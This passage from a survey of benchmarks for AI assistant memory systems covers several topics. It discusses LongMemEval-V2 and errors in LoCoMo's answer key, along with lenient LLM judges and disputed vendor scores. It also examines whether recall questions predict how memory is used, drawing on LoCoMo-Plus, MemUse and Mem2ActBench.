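| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| RAG over pages | 42.8 | 38.1 | 0.1 |
| RAG over pages and notes | 51.0 | 45.9 | 0.2 |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6 | 57.0 | 26.9 |
| Codex | 69.9 | 68.7 | 177.2 |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9 | 70.1 | 108.3 |

The team built both AgentRunbook systems. AgentRunbook-R stores pages, changes between pages, and notes about procedures in three separate collections, and a model writes a different search for each. AgentRunbook-C saves the trajectories as ordinary files and has OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, look through them. It also gives Codex a guide, summaries of the trajectories and a small program for inspecting them. On the longer histories, Codex without this help scored only 1.4 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The coding agents' file searches worked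 much better than similarity search, but they took minutes, while plain RAG took a fraction of a second.

The project page for *LongMemEval-V2* ranks systems on accuracy and speed together. The metric takes the best accuracy available within each time limit from 1 to 200 seconds and averages it over a logarithmic time scale, so the range from 1 to 10 seconds counts as much as the range from 10 to 100. A new system's score is how much it raises this average above that of the published systems.

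The oracle results repeat the earlier finding about reading, with larger differences. Qwen3.5-9B scored 59.6% when it received the complete trajectories that contained the answer, and 82.5% when it received only the relevant pages and notes on procedures. GPT-5.4-mini went from 65.3% to 86.3%, and reached 89.7% when it explored the trajectories as files through Codex. Some of the gain arose because complete trajectories could exceed the model's context window. Selecting the relevant pages also required human labels that no real memory system would have.

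The gain was less consistent on gotcha questions, where Qwen3.5-9B rose from 31.0% to 48.4% but GPT-5.4-mini barely changed (48.4% to 46.7%). Codex with the right trajectories scored 98.6% on static questions and 51.7% on gotchas. Of the five abilities, this one most resembles answering an indirect request, because the worker describes a situation without saying which past experience would explain it. The evidence is limited, though, because the published percentages fit a set of only about 29 gotcha questions. The annotators also treated these as the hardest to match with evidence, so some of the labelled trajectories may not have contained enough information to answer them.

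LongMemEval-V2 still tests memory by asking questions. In one, a system must say which page number to click first to reach the oldest of 37 orders, listed ten to a page (the answer is page 4). It can answer correctly without opening the site. Wu, Ji and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations. They chose to measure whether a memory system returns useful evidence, not whether an agent completes its task, which also depends on how well it plans and acts. The trajectories are also fixed in advance, so no agent has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier mistakes.

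## 2025 and 2026: high scores, faulty answer keys and lenient judges

LongMemEval-V2 is harder than its predecessor, but developers of memory systems still compete mostly on the original LongMemEval and on LoCoMo. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness the Memory*, surveyed 52 memory systems for language models from 2023 to 2026. These two benchmarks accounted for 62% of all pairings of a system with a benchmark. Every team reported accuracy, but only 21% reported any measure of speed or cost. Half used a single benchmark and reported neither speed nor cost.

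Both benchmarks are free to download, an LLM judge can grade the answers, and each gives a memory system a single percentage score that a company can advertise. Many of the published scores come from companies that sell memory products.

### Scores from developers and from outsiders

Scores on LoCoMo rose quickly. In *Mnemosyne* (October 2025), Jonelagadda, Hahn and colleagues reported 54.6% for their company's system, the second-highest overall score among the methods they compared and ahead of Mem0. In *Memanto* (2026), Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues reported 87.1% on LoCoMo and 89.8% on LongMemEval for a system that runs on their company's search engine. Memori Labs reported 81.95% for its product in *Releasing Our LoCoMo Benchmark Paper*, and AutoMem reported 89.27% after correcting its own evaluation code.

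Tests by outsiders are rarer. *HEAMS*, which the Quebec research institute Mila released in November 2026 with funding from Mozilla, tested four memory systems and two simple baselines. All six used the same answering model (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off), prompts and judge (GPT-4o mini). One baseline has no memory. The other, the in-context baseline, puts the most recent history in the prompt, up to a fixed number of tokens.

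| System | Tested by | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memanto | its developers | 87.1 | 89.8 |
| AutoMem | its developers | 89.3 | – |
| Memori | its developers | 82.0 | – |
| In-context baseline | Mila | 93.8 | 51.0 |
| HippoRAG 2 | Mila | 89.4 | 71.2 |
| MilaMem | Mila, which built it | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| Mem0 | Mila | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| Letta | Mila | 74.2 | 54.6 |
| No memory | Mila | 0.7 | 6.8 |

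No system in Mila's runs came near the 90% that some developers report on LongMemEval. The set-up probably explains part of the gap, since each search returned only ten memories and the answering model could not reason at length. Mila ran each configuration once and did not check the judge against human graders. With 500 questions, a score near 72% has a margin of error of about four points, so the order of MilaMem, HippoRAG 2 and Mem0 on LongMemEval may be due to chance.

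### Ninety-nine wrong answers

Penfield Labs checked the reference answers to LoCoMo's 1,540 non-adversarial questions and found that 99 (6.4%) were wrong. A system that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 93.6%.

Some of the reference answers contain facts that memory systems are never given. One identifies a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the speaker calls it only "this beauty", and the photo's caption reads "a red sports car". The model name appears only in the search text used to fetch the photo, and memory systems don't receive that text. Other answers get dates wrong. A speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the answer key gives a Sunday. In 24 questions, the key attributes something one friend said to the other, so a system that identifies the right speaker is marked wrong.

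Penfield mentions in a later post that it is working on its own memory project, so it competes with the companies whose scores it questions. But it published all 99 errors with its scripts, and other teams have found similar errors. For *LazyMem* (2026), three annotators checked 314 LoCoMo questions and found 19 faulty reference answers (6.1%), with wrong people, wrong dates and unsupported claims about time. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) write in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* that they had found many of the errors independently before they read Penfield's audit, though their company sells a memory system.

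The in-context baseline in *HEAMS* scored 93.8% on the same four question types, slightly above the 93.6% ceiling for a perfect system. The judge in that paper is given the supporting evidence as well as the reference answer, so it may accept a correct answer that contradicts a faulty key. It may also accept some wrong answers.

Petrov and colleagues also object to some questions where the answer key is right, mainly the open-domain ones. One question asks what John's financial status might be, and the expected answer is "Middle-class or wealthy". The only evidence is a remark that his children have so much and others don't. A system could store that remark perfectly and still lose the point because its answering model draws a different conclusion.

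LongMemEval has also been corrected. In September 2025, Wu and colleagues cleaned up its history sessions to prevent interference. A separate *Cleaned Version of LongMemEval*, used in Chroma's *Context Rot* study, leaves out ambiguous questions and fixes the oracle condition, where some inputs had lacked part of the evidence. Petrov and colleagues also mention a few reports of label errors in LongMemEval's code repository. None of these sources gives an error rate comparable to LoCoMo's 6.4%. Scores from early 2025 and from 2026 may be based on different versions of the text.

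### A judge that accepts vague answers

Penfield Labs also tested the judge, GPT-4o mini, using the settings and prompts of published evaluations. They generated a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic for each of the 1,540 questions, and the judge accepted 62.81% of these answers. It rejected about 89% of answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of the vague ones. A vague answer to a question about what pets Melanie has, for example, might be that she loves animals and often talks about hers.

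A judge that accepts vague wrong answers gives credit for a common kind of failure, in which a search finds the right conversation but the model gets no detail from it. Suppose two systems each answer 70% of the questions correctly. If the first system's wrong answers are all vague, the judge accepts about 63% of them and the system scores about 89%. If the second system's wrong answers are all specific, the judge accepts about 11% and the system scores about 73%. Real systems make both kinds of error, so the distortion is usually smaller than this 16-point gap.

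Penfield Labs go too far in concluding that score differences below 63% can't be interpreted with such a judge. The 63% applies only to one kind of wrong answer, and most answers from a good system are right. Annotators for *LazyMem* checked the judge's verdicts on real system answers. On LazyMem's own LoCoMo answers, the judge sometimes rejected correct answers but never accepted wrong ones. It made no mistakes on LazyMem's answers to 100 LongMemEval questions.

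Model judges and human graders disagree more when partial credit is possible. *A-TMA* (2026) compared a human grader with a 70-billion-parameter judge on 50 LoCoMo answers, each graded correct, partially correct or incorrect. They agreed on 72%. Many of the disagreements concerned relative dates such as "last week", or answers that named the right thing but left out a required detail. When correct and partially correct were merged, agreement was 93% across the full sample of 100 answers, half of which came from another benchmark.

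Scores on small question categories are noisy. Penfield calculates in its *Proposal* for a new benchmark that 56% of the comparisons between systems on single LoCoMo categories are indistinguishable from chance. An 80% score on the 96 open-domain questions has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

### Why published scores rarely compare

Mem0 and Zep, two companies that sell memory systems, published very different scores for the same product. In a 2025 paper, Mem0 claimed the best results on LoCoMo and reported a score of 65.99% for Zep. Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* reports 75.14%, about 10% above Mem0's best configuration in relative terms. According to Zep, Mem0 assigned both speakers the role of the user, so Zep's software treated them as one person whose identity changed with every message, and Mem0 put the dates in the message text instead of in Zep's field for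 them. Either mistake could plausibly hurt a system that tracks who said what and when. Zep also made an error and had to correct the score it first published.

A company can easily set up a rival's software badly, even in good faith, and each company tends to come first in its own comparison. On a benchmark that Petrov and colleagues designed, their system scored 97.1 and four rival products scored between 80.2 and 87.2. They invited the rival companies to run the tests with settings of their own choosing.

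Grading also differs, and scores can depend on the judge model as well as on the choice between F1 and an LLM judge. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated their evaluation on *MedMemoryBench*, a benchmark of conversations between patients and a medical assistant, with four judges. Mem0 scored 35.0% and came last of six systems with GPT-5.1 as the judge, but scored 48.3% and came fourth with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Letta came first with all four judges.

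Teams also choose different questions and answering models. Mem0, Zep and Mila all dropped LoCoMo's adversarial questions, while *Harness the Memory* used all 1,986 questions in the benchmark. Mem0's best score in its own 2025 paper was about 68%, but it scored 81.2% in Mila's test, which used a newer answering model. Mem0's software may also have improved, but the two scores can't show by how much. Abtahi and colleagues varied the prompt and the answering model as well as the search settings when they tested Memanto, and they acknowledge that benchmark scores increasingly reflect the model's reasoning rather than the memory's design.

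### When the whole history fits in the window

Models can now read 200,000 to a million tokens, more than a whole LoCoMo conversation or LongMemEval-S history, so a developer could give the model the full history instead of using a memory system. Zep raised this objection to LoCoMo in 2025, pointing out that in Mem0's own results the full-context baseline scored about 73% and Mem0's best configuration about 68%. Penfield Labs makes the same objection to LongMemEval-S, calling it a test of the context window rather than memory.

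The evidence from LoCoMo supports them. Mila's in-context baseline beat every memory system by more than four points. In *Harness the Memory*, the full-context baseline scored between 59% and 69% with three open models and came second each time to a system that stores memories as a graph of linked facts.

On LongMemEval, the baseline scored 51.0% in Mila's test, the lowest of all the systems with a memory. In *Harness the Memory*, it scored 11% to 19% on a LongMemEval subset, where the graph system scored 54% to 67%. A model may fail to find a few remarks in a history even when the whole history fits in its context window. GPT-4o scored 60.2% when the software company Mastra gave it the whole history, close to Wu and colleagues' result. Mastra's own memory system scored 84.2% with the same model.

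Penfield Labs attribute most of Mastra's 24-point gain to shortening the history until it fits comfortably in GPT-4o's window of 128,000 tokens. The gain is real, because shortening a history so that a model can use it is part of a memory system's job. But it is little evidence of how well Mastra would handle histories that could never fit.

Penfield Labs also predicts that the full-context baseline will keep climbing as context windows grow. Mila's 51.0% with a 2026 model doesn't show a rise, but it is a weak test of the prediction because the model ran with reasoning turned off and the fixed token limit may have cut the oldest sessions from some histories.

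Memory systems can also be worth using because they need fewer tokens per question. On Mila's conversational tests, the in-context baseline used between 98,000 and 238,000 tokens per question, while the memory systems used between 1,200 and 12,000. However, the memory systems took much longer to run because they had to store the history. On LongMemEval, the total running time per question was 813 seconds for Mem0 and 1,533 for HippoRAG 2, compared with under three for the baseline. That running time is acceptable if the system stores each chat once and answers questions about it for months, but LongMemEval asks only one question per history.

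### Longer and noisier histories

An assistant in daily use also accumulates chats unrelated to the question. Wang and colleagues, of Zhejiang University and the Chinese technology company Ant Group, call the resulting loss of accuracy memory saturation. They first looked for it in LoCoMo, using GPT-5.1 to add conversation about random everyday topics after each session while keeping the questions and their evidence the same. Scores fell across the methods they tested.

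They then repeated the experiment on their own data, which follows 20 simulated patients with chronic illnesses through about 100 sessions each over a year. The noisy version adds about 200 sessions per patient. Some contain general health questions, and others concern relatives, such as a father with high blood pressure, whose details a system could confuse with the patient's. They tested the memory after every ten sessions. The table gives average accuracy for six of the 13 methods.

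| Method | Patient's own sessions | With added sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Full context (128,000-token window) | 51.6 | 38.8 |
| Letta | 51.2 | 41.6 |
| MemOS | 48.2 | 41.0 |
| A-Mem | 44.8 | 29.3 |
| Similarity search over stored memories | 42.2 | 40.8 |
| Mem0 | 39.2 | 35.8 |

All 13 averages fell. Simple similarity search lost little and rose from sixth place to third, within a point of the best system. A-Mem, which reorganizes its notes as new ones arrive, lost more than 15 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that noisy sessions mislead systems that select what to keep, so key facts are never stored. The full-context result is simpler to explain, because a patient's own sessions come to about a million tokens, eight times the size of the window, and the added sessions would push out still more of the evidence.

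BEAM, another benchmark, addresses the context-window objection by using conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens, the longest of which don't fit in a million-token window. The judge scores each point that a good answer should contain as 0, 0.5 or 1. Mila counts the answer as correct if the average is at least 0.5, so a half-complete answer can pass.

Mila ran BEAM at three lengths, up to a million tokens:

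| System | 100K | 500K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 59.7 |
| MilaMem | 59.8 | 52.6 | 57.3 |
| Letta | 51.5 | 43.9 | 45.9 |
| Mem0 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 44.9 |
| In-context baseline | 50.8 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| No memory | 13.8 | 13.9 | 15.6 |

HippoRAG 2 did almost as well on million-token conversations as on 100,000-token ones, while the in-context baseline lost 21 points. But the baseline used only about 122,000 tokens per question at the two longer lengths, at most a quarter of a 500,000-token conversation and an eighth of a million-token one. Its score shows that recent text alone is not enough, but it doesn't show how well a model with a million-token window would do if it read everything.

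Penfield's *Proposal* would set the length at one to two million tokens, on the grounds that this is long enough to require a real search and short enough for independent researchers to afford. It also proposes 400 questions in each category, an error rate below 1% in the answer key, and a judge that rejects more than 95% of deliberately wrong answers.

### Do the rankings hold under one set-up?

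*HEAMS* held the agent, prompts and judge fixed and found that no system led on every benchmark. HippoRAG 2 came first at all three BEAM lengths, and MilaMem came first on LongMemEval. The in-context baseline led on LoCoMo and on STALE, which tests whether an agent notices that a stored fact is out of date. Mem0 ranked behind HippoRAG 2 on all four benchmarks, so its claim to be the best doesn't hold in this comparison. Mila did not test Zep, so its results can't settle the dispute between Zep and Mem0.

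Rankings also change between studies. Mem0 beat Letta by 16 points on LongMemEval in Mila's test, but Letta beat Mem0 by 12 on the medical conversations in MedMemoryBench. HippoRAG 2, which led Mila's BEAM test, came second to last of 13 on MedMemoryBench. The two studies use different answering models, judges and search settings, and each connects the products to its own test software. Mila warns that its adapters can't support every feature of the original systems. Letta, for example, normally manages an agent's memory through its own agents, and a common interface leaves out part of that design.

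*Harness the Memory* avoids some of this trouble by comparing ways of storing memories instead of products. Its 11 methods include keyword search, similarity search, graphs of linked facts, trees of summaries, lessons drawn from past attempts, further training of the model, and the full-context baseline. Huang, Zhang and colleagues ran them with three open models under the same prompts and used GPT-4o mini for all extra processing. The main comparison leaves out Mem0, Zep and MemGPT, Letta's predecessor, because their distinguishing feature is how they manage memories, which this design holds constant.

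The graph method had the highest accuracy on both LoCoMo and the LongMemEval subset with all three models, but it took 26 to 29 seconds per LoCoMo question, compared with 0.3 to 2.4 seconds for keyword search. Its advantage disappeared when an agent had to carry out tasks. With the larger Qwen3 model, stored lessons from earlier attempts did best on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home, and plain keyword search did best on difficult coding problems.

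Retrieving more memories helped models answer questions about conversations but made agents in ALFWorld worse at their tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured attention in one of the models and found that it shifted from the rest of the prompt to the retrieved memories as that block grew. The block contains the answer to a question about the past, but an agent in a simulated kitchen also has to attend to its current surroundings.

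## Early 2026: the argument that a question gives the retrieval away

Better answer keys and stricter judges would remove many of the faults in LoCoMo and LongMemEval scores. In early 2026 several research groups raised an objection that those repairs would not address. They argued that a question about a stored fact gives the memory system clues about what to retrieve.

In *ActMem*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to RULER, BABILong, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, arguing that all four test passive retrieval more than the use of memory in decisions. In their example, a user complains that a teething puppy is chewing everything in the house, and later asks where to buy sago palms, which are highly poisonous to dogs. LightMem, one of the memory systems they tested, retrieved notes about luxury hotels and cooking, then explained how to find the plants nearby.

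The argument has five steps:

1. A direct question, such as "What pets do I have?", tells the system that the user wants something from memory.
2. The question often names the fact or comes close to naming it, so a search for similar text finds the record.
3. A request for sago palms does neither. To answer it well, the system has to notice that the puppy matters, and nothing in the request mentions animals.
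4. Whoever wrote the direct question has therefore already done the noticing.
5. A system that never notices anything can still answer every direct question correctly, so a high score doesn't show that it will use a fact when nobody asks for it.

This argument can support a weak claim, that a system with good recall scores may still fail to use the facts it recalls, or a strong one, that recall scores barely predict use. Similarly, someone who does well on a written driving test may still drive badly, but people with good marks might drive better on average. The strong claim denies even that kind of average relationship. One system that recalls a fact and then ignores it is enough to prove the weak claim, but testing the strong claim requires comparing many systems.

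### NoLiMa: a question that shares no words with its needle

Researchers had already used ordinary questions to test the part of the argument about naming the fact. NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025), short for "no literal matching", is a needle-in-a-haystack test in which the question and the needle share as few words as possible. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" A search for "Dresden" finds nothing, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. The same needle can support a question that needs one more step, such as who has been to Saxony, the state whose capital is Dresden.

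According to *HeadMem* (2026), the needle set has 58 combinations of needle and question. Testing each one with the needle at five depths in shuffled book text gives 290 prompts per context length.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports NoLiMa scores for two small open models. It also tests a method that uses the question to adjust how a model represents each token's position.

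| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the adjustment | 56.5 | 54.9 | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with the adjustment | 38.0 | 33.2 | 20.9 | 8.3 |

Both models scored poorly at 4,000 tokens and much worse at 32,000. They may lack information about where some of the landmarks are, which would lower their scores at any length. But changing how Qwen2.5-7B handles position raised its score by 20 points at 4,000 tokens. That change adds no geographic knowledge, so the gain suggests that the model had often learned the connection but failed to find the needle. Both models are small, so their results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would score.

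*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the test to texts of a million characters and requires the model to cite the needle as well as answer, so guessing the right name is no longer enough. Some versions add a second needle that either agrees with general knowledge or contradicts it. A contradictory needle can show whether a model is following the text or relying on its training.

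NoLiMa's questions don't repeat the needle's wording. But "Which character has been to Dresden?" still signals that the text contains the answer, that the answer is a character, and that the model has to search for it. The user who wants sago palms gives no sign that a search is needed.

### LoCoMo-Plus: a remark that matters later

*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed that signal too. In its opening example, a user says they are preparing for an important exam and want to minimize distractions. Many unrelated turns later, the user asks whether to start a TV series that everybody is discussing. Taken alone, the question has several reasonable answers, but a reply that recommends the series without mentioning the exam ignores what the user said earlier.

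Li, Guo and colleagues call the early remark the cue and the later message the trigger. The cue places a constraint c on the reply, and the set of acceptable replies is:

A_c = {a : a is consistent with c}

A LoCoMo question has one reference answer, while any reply in this set is correct, whatever its wording. The benchmark has 401 cue-trigger pairs of four kinds. These examples come from the paper's appendix:

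| Kind | Cue | Trigger, weeks or months later |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The speaker gave up sugary drinks after a cousin's diabetes diagnosis | The speaker barely recognizes the person who used to grab whatever sounded good |
| State | The speaker feels hollow after the boss yelled about a mistake | The speaker has redesigned the workflow so that the mistake can't happen again |
| Goal | The speaker is saving for a vintage convertible | The speaker's happiest moments come from camping trips, not from buying things |
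| Value | The speaker turns down rushed projects to protect the team | The speaker realizes that their own family looks exhausted |

The team built the pairs in six steps:

1. Language models wrote two-line dialogues, in which one person reveals something and the other gives a short reply that closes the subject.
2. People kept only the cues that an assistant would do well to remember.
3. A model wrote five possible triggers for each cue. Its instructions were to avoid the cue's nouns and verbs and to set the trigger at least a week later.
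4. The team discarded pairs that were too similar, using two measures. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight. MPNet is an embedding model, which compares texts by meaning.
5. People checked that a helpful reply to each remaining trigger really depended on the cue.
6. The team inserted each cue into one of the long LoCoMo conversations and placed the trigger after a suitable gap.

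The model receives the trigger as the next line of the conversation, with no hint that its memory is being tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judges whether the reply acknowledges the cue or adapts to it.

Li, Guo and colleagues ran 17 set-ups on both benchmarks, and none scored above 27% on LoCoMo-Plus. The table shows six of them.

| Set-up | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole conversation | 71.8 | 26.1 |
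| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 63.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o with A-Mem | 59.6 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o with the best similarity search | 45.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole conversation | 45.3 | 9.6 |

When GPT-4o read the whole conversation, the cue was always in its context window without any search, so its errors were failures to apply the cue.

### How much of the drop is due to memory

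GPT-4o's 42-point drop is between two different sets of questions, and the LoCoMo-Plus items might be hard even for a model that has just read the cue. An oracle condition, with the cue placed directly beside the trigger, would test this, but Li, Guo and colleagues do not report one. They did test the effect of length on 100 items of each type. As the conversation grew, performance on the new items fell sharply while recall of simple facts held up, which suggests that length causes part of the difficulty.

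Other benchmarks show how much such a control can matter. In *EverMemBench* (2026), which uses conversations among several people, models answered only 26% of the multi-step questions correctly even in the oracle condition, so a low score there would be weak evidence of poor memory. In InMind, the benchmark with the macaron request, the model applied the fact in 84.0% of cases when it was in the prompt, but in at most 14.4% when any of six memory systems had to retrieve it, so the difficulty of the task itself can't account for most of the gap.

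The actual drop on LoCoMo-Plus may be much smaller than the published one. Shi (2026), in *Madeleine*, ran the benchmark's released code and got very different scores. A rerun of T-Mem, the memory system that *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang et al., 2026) reports as the best on the benchmark, also produced very different scores. The published GPT-4.1 mini score in the table is the baseline from *JustMem* (2026), a paper on another memory system.

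| Set-up | Published | Shi's rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 21.1 | 44.8 (58 items) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, whole conversation | 21.7 | 37.7 |
| T-Mem | 74.8 | 51.9 |

The 44.8% score is based on only 58 items, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way, which still excludes 21.1%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 44.9% on all 401 items with the official judge. If GPT-4o's true score is near 45%, its drop from LoCoMo is about 18 points rather than 42. Shi does not identify the cause. The released code gives the model an instruction written for these questions, which may help it.

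T-Mem's lead over plain GPT-4o is 54 points as published and seven in the reruns, although the two use different prompts. Shi's run may not match the published settings, because the released code retrieves ten passages and the paper describes five. Shi also found the text of several test items among the examples in T-Mem's prompt, but leaving those items out barely changed the rerun score.

The judge's instructions are also narrower than the definition of a correct reply. If the assistant tells the user with the exam to save the series for a free weekend, the advice is consistent with the exam but doesn't show that the assistant remembered it, and the judge is instructed to mark generic replies wrong. Some of the other triggers are not requests. When somebody has redesigned a workflow so that a mistake can't recur, congratulating them seems a good reply, and reminding them that their boss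 yelled at them may be unkind. On such items, a low score may reflect tact or a difference of opinion about when to bring up the past.

The triggers may also hide their cues less well than intended. The team's prompt asked for triggers that similarity-based search could not connect to the cue, and the filter used MPNet, a model from 2020. BM25 finds only 6% of the cues among its top ten results. But in Shi's tests, two recent embedding models missed only 11% and 13% of the causal cues in their top ten, and between 33% and 43% of the goal and value cues.

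Shi also had four people rewrite 200 of the triggers. Keyword search found 39% of the cues from these rewrites, because they share more words with the cues than the generated triggers do. The writers could see the cues and may have borrowed from them, so 39% could be too high. Still, real users may leave more hints than LoCoMo-Plus allows for.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar with ActMemEval, their benchmark of 327 requests like the one for sago palms. The average similarity between request and evidence is 0.232, compared with 0.347 for LongMemEval's questions. Plain RAG still retrieved 85.6% of the needed facts, more than any other system they ran with the same model, DeepSeek-V3. This conflicts with their conclusion that simple similarity search can't find the evidence. Plain RAG answered only 61.8% of the requests correctly. Their own system retrieved 71.7% of the facts but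 answered 76.5% of the requests correctly, because it also uses a model to identify what could go wrong if the user went ahead. Most of plain RAG's failures on this benchmark therefore seem to come after retrieval.

### In defence of questions

A system can't use a fact it never stored, so use depends on recall. An assistant that can't say what its user is allergic to when asked can't be expected to adjust a recipe for the allergy. Low recall scores are therefore informative even if high ones are not, and a developer whose system fails direct questions knows to repair the memory store first.

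Direct questions also take less work to produce, and their errors are easier to trace. Li, Guo and colleagues needed two rounds of human checking to produce 401 pairs, and their judge still agreed with people less often (0.80 and 0.82) than people agreed with each other (0.90). One disagreement concerned a LoCoMo question whose answer key gives the wrong day. Both human graders followed the key and marked the model's reply wrong, while the judge checked the dialogue and marked it right. A reader can settle that dispute by checking one line of the conversation, but no line shows whether an assistant should have mentioned a cousin's diabetes.

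The older benchmarks do test more than direct recall. LoCoMo includes a dialogue task and open-domain questions, and LongMemEval includes requests for recommendations. But these parts have little effect on the scores that people quote, because most evaluations skip the dialogue task and few of the questions they use are open-domain.

Questions that need several facts do not name all of them either. BABILong's question about the milk never mentions Mary, whose movements decide the answer. A harder task in Yang and colleagues' LongBioBench asks the model to find two people whose ages differ by a given number of years. The question names nobody, so the model has to plan which biographies to compare. It was the only task on which most models fell well short of a perfect score even with only 2,000 tokens of text. The complaint that a question names the fact does not apply to such questions. However,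 the model can still tell from the question that the answer is in the text, so it never has to decide whether to look.

### Do recall scores predict use?

The results of Li, Guo and colleagues count against the strong claim. Eleven of their set-ups were language models that read the whole conversation, and these rank in nearly the same order on LoCoMo and LoCoMo-Plus. Only four pairs of neighbours change places, and the rank correlation is 0.96. A model that is better at answering questions about a conversation is usually better at acting on it too, probably because both depend on general ability. The scores themselves differ greatly between the two benchmarks, but choosing a model by its LoCoMo score would have worked well for LoCoMo-Plus.

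The relation is weaker when the model stays the same and only the memory changes. With GPT-4o, replacing the best similarity search with A-Mem added 14 points on LoCoMo and less than two on LoCoMo-Plus. With 401 items, a two-point gap may be chance.

Guo and colleagues provide a sharper example by removing parts of T-Mem. When T-Mem stores a passage, a model writes descriptions of the scene and of future situations in which the passage might matter, and the system searches these descriptions as well as the passage. A seafood allergy, for instance, might matter when somebody is choosing a restaurant for a team dinner. Removing both kinds of description lowered T-Mem's score from 80.3% to 79.9% on LoCoMo and from 74.8% to 52.6% on LoCoMo-Plus. A developer who tuned the system on LoCoMo alone would have seen little reason to keep them. Three of T-Mem's authors also worked on LoCoMo-Plus, and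 Shi's rerun did not reproduce the 74.8%, but all the versions in this comparison ran under one protocol.

In *When Users Don't Ask*, Chang and Chen (2026) instead reworded LoCoMo's questions as things people might say in conversation, including implicit remarks. Across five memory systems, the resulting benchmark, LoCoMo-Conv, exposed retrieval failures that the original questions had hidden. They also found that good retrieval did not always lead to good replies. Sometimes a memory made a reply fit the conversation better even though the reply never stated the fact. A judge that looks for the fact would give no credit for this, so tests of use can understate how much a memory helped.

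The best evidence from real users comes from *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), in which forty people talked to "Luke", an AI diary companion built on GPT-4.1 mini, for four months. Each of their 1,872 sessions used one of seven memory set-ups, chosen at random, ranging from a summary of past conversations to that summary plus the full history. Accuracy on existing question-answering benchmarks ranged from 19.7% to 70.1% across the set-ups, but users' satisfaction hardly varied. But average satisfaction is an insensitive measure of memory here, because every set-up included the summary and people referred back to earlier conversations in only about one message in 73.

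The researchers collected 72 moments at which a user had explicitly referred to something from an earlier session. In one, the user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended. The model had the full history in its context, but it replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind and named no music. When the researchers asked it directly about the music, it listed the artists.

Across the 72 moments, the model with the full history correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts, the highest score of the seven set-ups. Its conversational replies contained only 7.9% of those facts. This figure exaggerates the failure, since a natural reply would not repeat every fact, and even the researchers' example of a good reply names just one artist. A fairer measure is whether the reply showed any memory of the subject. Only 22.2% of the model's replies did, the lowest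 share of the seven set-ups, even though it had the best recall.

The users' ratings loosely fit this pattern. In the 48 of these sessions with usable ratings, satisfaction had a rank correlation of 0.29 with showing memory of the subject, which is barely distinguishable from chance, and 0.03 with accuracy on direct questions.

None of the objections to LoCoMo-Plus affect the weak claim, because it doesn't depend on that benchmark. In both Luke's replies and the macaron recipe, a system gives a fact when asked but ignores it when it matters. The strong claim is too broad as stated. Recall scores seem to be a reasonable guide to which language model will make better use of what it reads, but they are a poor guide to which memory system to attach to a given model, which is the choice companies most often quote them for.

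## Early 2026: scoring memory by the action taken

LoCoMo-Plus scores an assistant's replies, so a judge has to decide whether a reply shows enough awareness of an old remark, and reasonable people disagree about that. Actions are easier to score. If a user has set a budget of $500 and the agent searches for flights with a limit of $800, the search is wrong whatever the agent writes alongside it. Two benchmarks from early 2026 score memory by actions. In Mem2ActBench (January), the agent has to fill in a command with details the user gave in earlier sessions. In MemoryArena (February), it has to work through a chain of tasks, such as purchases that must fit one another, and it loses its immediate context after each one.

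### Mem2ActBench: working backwards from the command

A tool call is a structured command that names a program and gives a value for each of its settings, such as a flight search with a destination, a date and a maximum price. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mem2ActBench*, start with a complete call and end with the request that should lead to it:

1. They collect 2,029 sessions of about 13 turns each, adapted from two public sets of tool-use examples and a set of ordinary chats.
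2. A language model extracts facts from the sessions, puts them in order and drops the contradictions. In one example, the user goes from vegetarian to vegan, so the model discards a remark about liking fish.
3. The model chooses a tool that suits these facts and fills in its settings. Each value has to come from the facts, or from the tool's defaults where no fact applies.
4. A second model writes a request that would lead to this call but leaves out the remembered values.
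5. A program rejects requests that contain the values. Then another model, which sees only the request and the tool's documentation, tries to reconstruct the call. The item stays only if that model fails.

For example, a user who earlier gave a budget of $500 says, "Find a flight that fits the budget I mentioned earlier". The correct call sets a price limit of 500. A request for a place that serves pasta and pizza was filtered out because a model can infer that the cuisine is Italian without any history.

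Human annotators checked 200 of the remaining 400 tasks and judged that 91.3% could not be completed from the request alone. If the rest are similar, about 35 of the 400 don't need memory.

The requests are less indirect than the one for macarons. Shen and colleagues told the model that wrote them to name the topic and use phrases such as "as usual" and "like I said before", so that it would be clear which past conversation the user meant. Each request therefore still cues the agent to look something up and indicates roughly where, though it hides the value.

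### Finding the value and filling it in

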